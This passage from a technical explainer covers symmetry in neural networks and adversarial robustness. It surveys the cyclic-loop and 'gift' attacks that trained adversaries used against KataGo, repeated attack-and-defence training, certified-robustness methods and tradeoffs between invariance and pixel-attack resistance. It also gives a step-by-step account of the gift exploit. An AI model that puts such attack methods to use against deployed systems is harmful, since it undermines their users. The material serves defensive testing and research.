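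But even an imperfect symmetry can be useful. When Wang made a simulated world less symmetric, the equivariant network's error on unfamiliar orientations rose but stayed below the unconstrained network's, even after more than half the symmetry had been removed.

A middle way, which Domina and colleagues recommend, is to find out which parts of the symmetry a network fails to learn and build in only those. They reduced the symmetry errors of a trained PET model by adjusting just its final weights.

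Finally, a rare error can matter more than a small difference in average accuracy. A chemist who wants the average properties of liquid water can accept a slight asymmetry, but one who needs forces to balance exactly cannot. The following choices are starting points, and an engineer should compare the options using the same data and training time.

| Situation | What to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
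| Few examples and an exact symmetry | Build it in, or augment and train for many passes | Brehmer and colleagues found that augmentation closed the gap only after thousands of passes |
| Plenty of data, and speed matters | Augmentation with a fast architecture | PET matched the best equivariant force fields |
| A fixed budget of training time | A trial of both | An equivariant network may learn more per operation but run more slowly |
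| A huge group, such as all orders of a list | Build it in | Training can't cover enough of the group |
| A small group, as in Go | Augmentation, with orbit averaging if answers must match exactly | Eight runs cover every version |
| An approximate symmetry | Limited augmentation or a partly constrained network | Full versions of both methods can remove useful information |
| Only average results matter | Augmentation, with occasional checks against an average over rotations | Langer and colleagues found no measurable effect in liquid water |
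| A tiny violation could change the result | Build it in, or enforce it while the program runs | Bigi and colleagues saw a titanium crystal change its structure |

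## Checking whether a repair makes the model harder to exploit

After repairing a model, a tester should repeat the symmetry test on new inputs, because the repair may have corrected only the positions that revealed the fault. The tester should then train a new attacker against the repaired model. If the old attacker now loses, the repair has stopped the attack it learned against the original model, but a slight variation of that attack may still work.

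The best evidence comes from Go. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the cyclic attack, in which an opponent captures a chain that forms a closed loop. They trained new attackers the same way as the original and gave them the same 600 visits per move. Every defence lost to at least one new attacker.

### Training on the positions that caused trouble

In December 2022, KataGo began to start some of its training games from hand-written positions with dangerous loops. These were about one game in 1,250 at first, and later a few in every thousand as players found more examples. The defence worked perfectly against the original attacker, which never beat the retrained network. But when researchers continued the attacker's training against newer KataGo networks, it started to win again:

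| KataGo network | KataGo's visits per move | Retrained attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues summarise this as a recovery from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence. They don't give a visit count for the 92%, which presumably comes from games where KataGo searched less.

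Training the attacker that beat the May 2024 network took the equivalent of 3,671 days on one graphics processor, compared with 41,511 days for the KataGo network. All but 293 of the attacker's days went into training its predecessors, so the attack took even less compute for someone who already had an earlier attacker.

The new attack used a larger, oblong ring. A person would recognise the trick and defend in the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured. David Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks the network doesn't generalise to the new shape because fights around rings vary in so many ways. The ring can be large or small, the stones inside it can be safe or doomed, and every chain nearby can have a different number of liberties. The network's training on other fights doesn't carry over well to these rare ones. An attacker needs only one kind of fight that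 the network misjudges, and has no reason to look for others once it is winning.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker from an early version of the original one, saved before it had discovered loops. It found a different weakness, and beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 or so that make this network superhuman. Its training took only 6% as much computing power as KataGo's. The trick works like this:

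1. KataGo adds a stone to one of its own, making a chain of two that the attacker can capture immediately.
2. The attacker captures both stones by playing one.
3. KataGo would like to retake that stone, but this would recreate the board as it stood before step 1, which the rules forbid.
4. Because KataGo can't retake, some of the attacker's dead stones come back to life.

A human player would not offer the two stones. KataGo's input marks the moves that the repetition rule currently forbids, but in step 1 the forbidden move is still two moves away.

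Go has several versions of the repetition rule, and KataGo's network takes the current version as an input. Wu found that switching versions did not change the network's predictions in these positions. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised, because the choice of version almost never matters and similar shapes often arise in ordinary games where giving up the two stones does no harm.

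Here too, the network fails to respond to a change that matters, and a rotation test could easily miss this failure. A tester could find it by switching the repetition rule in positions where the rule decides the game and checking whether the network's output changes. Longer searches protect KataGo better against this attack than against loops, because the attack takes only two or three moves.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

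If one round of training only blocks one attack, repeating the process might eventually block them all. Tseng and colleagues tried this with the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, they trained the program until it learned to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against a frozen copy of the improved program. The program played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

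With at least 16 visits, each new version usually beat the attacker it had trained against, and all the earlier ones too. It remembered the old attacks because its training data still included games from every previous round. But after nine rounds, new attackers could still beat it:

| Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% |
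| Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| New attacker, trained from an early version | 512 | 81% |
| The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| New attacker, trained from the original one | 512 | 91% |

The paper also reports a 90% win rate for the ninth attacker, again without a visit count. All the attackers in the table still used loops, although the first new attacker had started from a version that did not use them.

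A 42% win rate for the attacker doesn't show that the program's exploitability is above zero, because a perfect player would win at least half its games against the program. The result is still bad, because Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur could defend against these attackers virtually every time.

The defence helped when the program searched for longer. The first new attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. It reached a win rate above 60% at 256 visits sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program. But its training then stalled, and it never became a threat at 4,096 visits.

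The defence also made the program weaker in ordinary play, which testing only against attackers would not have shown. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 version beat the defended one in 66% of games, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

### What a transformer rules out

Wu's account of how KataGo miscounts a loop's liberties depends on KataGo's convolutional layers, which pass information only between nearby points. Transformers don't have this limit, and *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, gives this as a reason to expect them to handle loops better.

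Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer through self-play. They estimate that it plays as well as the best professionals at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic attacker. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the same strategy, also beat the transformer.

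This attack took more computing power relative to its target's training than the earlier one did. Retraining the attacker took about 73% as much computing power as training the transformer, which had received far less training than KataGo.

The experiment shows that a network can have this weakness without convolutional layers. Those layers might still make the weakness worse, and a much deeper transformer might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues cite another study in which a network that combined convolutional and transformer designs was more robust to a set of loop positions than a similar convolutional network, but still vulnerable.

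They suggest that self-play is the more likely cause. A program that only plays against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side knows how to attack a loop, building one doesn't lose games, so little in training teaches the program that loops are dangerous.

A second weakness fits this explanation. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes three games between the transformer and professionals. The transformer won two and lost the other after misplaying the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening. Earlier Go programs had the same problem, which KataGo overcame by training on specially constructed positions. The transformer was not trained on such positions, and the problem came back. But the opening is difficult, so this might have happened with another training method too.

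A direct test would keep the network the same and change its opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of players, or using methods that aim for unexploitable play, as DeepMind did for the board game Stratego. The nine rounds of attack and defence were a small step in this direction. They covered few attacks because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

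### KataGo since 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site lists much stronger ones, including a large network that became available in April 2026. The site rates networks by their games against other KataGo networks, and these games are unlikely to reveal a weakness they all share.

KataGo also released a transformer design in 2026. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go review service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither the KataGo release nor the announcement reports a test against a newly trained attacker. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that Go programs still struggle with loops, among other things.

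The new networks may be harder to attack, but higher ratings and a switch to transformers don't show that they are. The May 2024 network was far stronger than any human and still lost to this kind of attack, as did the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained.

### What exact symmetry protects against

Unlike these defences, an exactly invariant network has the symmetry built in. If it is invariant to rotation, an opponent gains nothing by rotating the input, because f(gx) = f(x) for every rotation g. Approximate symmetry also helps. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found that rotation-equivariant image classifiers were significantly less vulnerable than ordinary networks to attacks that shift or rotate the image.

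But attackers can also change individual pixels. If δ is the change, invariance puts no limit on how far f(x + δ) can be from f(x). It only ensures that the attack works equally well in every orientation:

f(gx + gδ) = f(g(x + δ)) = f(x + δ)

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) use this argument in *Can we have it all?* to show that the best attack of a given size fools an invariant classifier equally often on original and transformed images. Likewise, if a Go program is exactly equivariant throughout, including its search, an opponent who finds a winning sequence can play it in any of the eight orientations.

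Symmetry might still help against pixel changes indirectly, by making the network simpler. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their attack calculates which pixel changes would most increase the network's error, makes a small change in that direction and repeats, while keeping each pixel within a fixed limit. They compared a network equivariant to quarter turns with an ordinary network that had practised on attacked images, a method called *adversarial training*:

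| Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary network with adversarial training | Equivariant network without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67.0% correct | 65.0% correct |
| 0.03 | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 42.1% | 37.8% |

The equivariant network did nearly as well without training on attacked images. This is surprising because, in Kamath and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network without adversarial training got only 0.05% of images right when an attacker could change each pixel by about 0.03.

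The paper's theory doesn't explain the result. It proves that an equivariant network's sensitivity is stable along the orbit of an image, but under quarter turns that orbit is just four separate images. No small pixel change turns one of these images into another, so the theorem doesn't cover the changes used in the attack.

The benefit also depended on the design. Wang, Uddin and colleagues attacked photographs that already had noise, blur or other damage, with a pixel limit of 0.01. An ordinary network got 7.3% right on average, and one with an added rotation-equivariant branch got 13.6%. Adding a third branch for changes of size reduced accuracy to 3.0%, although that design was the most robust of the five on undamaged photographs. With a limit of 0.04, every design scored below 0.3%. As in Go, the high scores would be more convincing if the networks kept them under an attack designed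 for these networks.

### Guarantees against small changes

No experiment can try every attack, but in some cases a proof can cover them all. A proof first needs a definition of robustness that allows the correct answer to change when the input rotates. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, let the attacker make a small change, turning x into x′, and then apply any transformation g from the group. Before comparing the outputs, they undo the transformation. The prediction is robust if

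distance between f(x) and g⁻¹f(gx′) ≤ δ

for every g and every x′ within a distance ε of x. Here δ is the largest acceptable change in the output.

Suppose a network predicts a force of (3, 0) on an atom. An attacker moves the atoms slightly and rotates the molecule 90° anticlockwise, and the network now predicts (0.1, 2.9). The two predictions are 4.1 apart, but rotating the second one back gives (2.9, −0.1), which is only 0.14 from the first, so the attack caused little error in the prediction.

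If the network is equivariant, then g⁻¹f(gx′) = f(x′), so the condition no longer depends on the rotation g. A proof that the network resists small changes to its input therefore also covers small changes followed by any rotation. Without equivariance, a proof would have to cover every rotation separately.

Schuchardt and colleagues obtain such proofs with *randomised smoothing*. They add random noise to many copies of the input and combine the network's outputs, for example by majority vote. Two similar inputs produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so the combined outputs can't differ much. The noise must be equally likely in every direction, and the method of combining outputs must also respect the symmetry, or the smoothed model can lose it.

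They applied this to a network that predicts the forces in small molecules. When the atoms' positions changed by up to 2 femtometres, the guaranteed limit on the change in the predicted forces was on average 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's ordinary error. But a chemical bond is roughly 50,000 times longer than 2 femtometres, so the guarantee covers tiny measurement errors but not the much larger movements of atoms in a warm molecule.

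This kind of guarantee is a poor fit for Go because it assumes that similar inputs should have similar answers, and in Go a single stone can decide the game.

### When one kind of robustness costs another

Making a network more symmetric can make it easier to fool with small changes. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) study a task with only two images, a white dot and a black dot, each on a grey background. Suppose each image has 1,024 pixels, with grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1. A linear classifier that ignores shifts has to give every pixel the same weight, so it can only use the total brightness, which is 1 for one image and −1 for the other. Darkening every pixel of the first image by just over 1/1,024 makes the total negative and changes the answer. A classifier without this constraint could use only the dot's pixel, which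 would have to change by more than 1 to change the answer. Singla and colleagues also found that shift invariance reduced robustness in realistic networks.

Kamath and colleagues found a similar conflict between rotations and pixel changes. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, then measured its accuracy on unaltered images, on randomly rotated ones and on images in which an attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range:

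| Training | Unaltered | Rotated | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| With rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0% |
| With attacks | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| With attacks, then with rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0% |
| With rotations, then with attacks | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| With both from the start | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| With both, increasing gradually | 65.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% |

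When Kamath and colleagues trained a network to resist rotations and pixel changes one after the other, in either order, it lost the robustness it had learned first. Gradually increasing both the rotations and the pixel changes during training gave a better compromise than using both at full strength from the start. Networks with group convolutions also became easier to attack with pixel changes as the rotations in their training got larger.

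Kamath and colleagues also prove that a conflict can be unavoidable, using an artificial task. In this task, one feature is hard to attack and gives the right answer with probability p, while many weak features are more accurate together but easy to attack. If s is a classifier's accuracy on transformed inputs and a is its accuracy under attack, then

a ≤ 1 − s(1 − p)/p

If p is 0.6 and s is 95%, a can be at most 37%. But if p is 0.95, a classifier can reach 95% on both accuracies by using only the feature that is hard to attack. The theorem therefore implies a serious conflict between the two accuracies only when a task lacks a reliable feature that is hard to attack.

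### An acceptance checklist

A tester can accept a repair with some confidence if it passes these checks:

1. The violation rate has fallen on new inputs, including rare ones, both with and without search.
2. The model still responds to changes that should alter its answer, such as a different repetition rule in a position where the rule matters.
3. The old attacks fail at several visit counts.
4. Several newly trained attackers fail too, and at least one of them started from a version that didn't know the old attack.
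5. If an attacker does succeed, training it took much more computing power than before the repair. The tester should report this cost together with the win rate and the number of visits.
6. Extra search helps the model against the attacker about as much as it helps against a fixed copy of itself. A much slower improvement suggests a blind spot that search can't easily correct.
7. A person of ordinary skill, taking over at the critical moment and without hindsight, could not consistently have avoided the model's losses.
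8. The model has kept its ordinary strength and its resistance to other kinds of attack.
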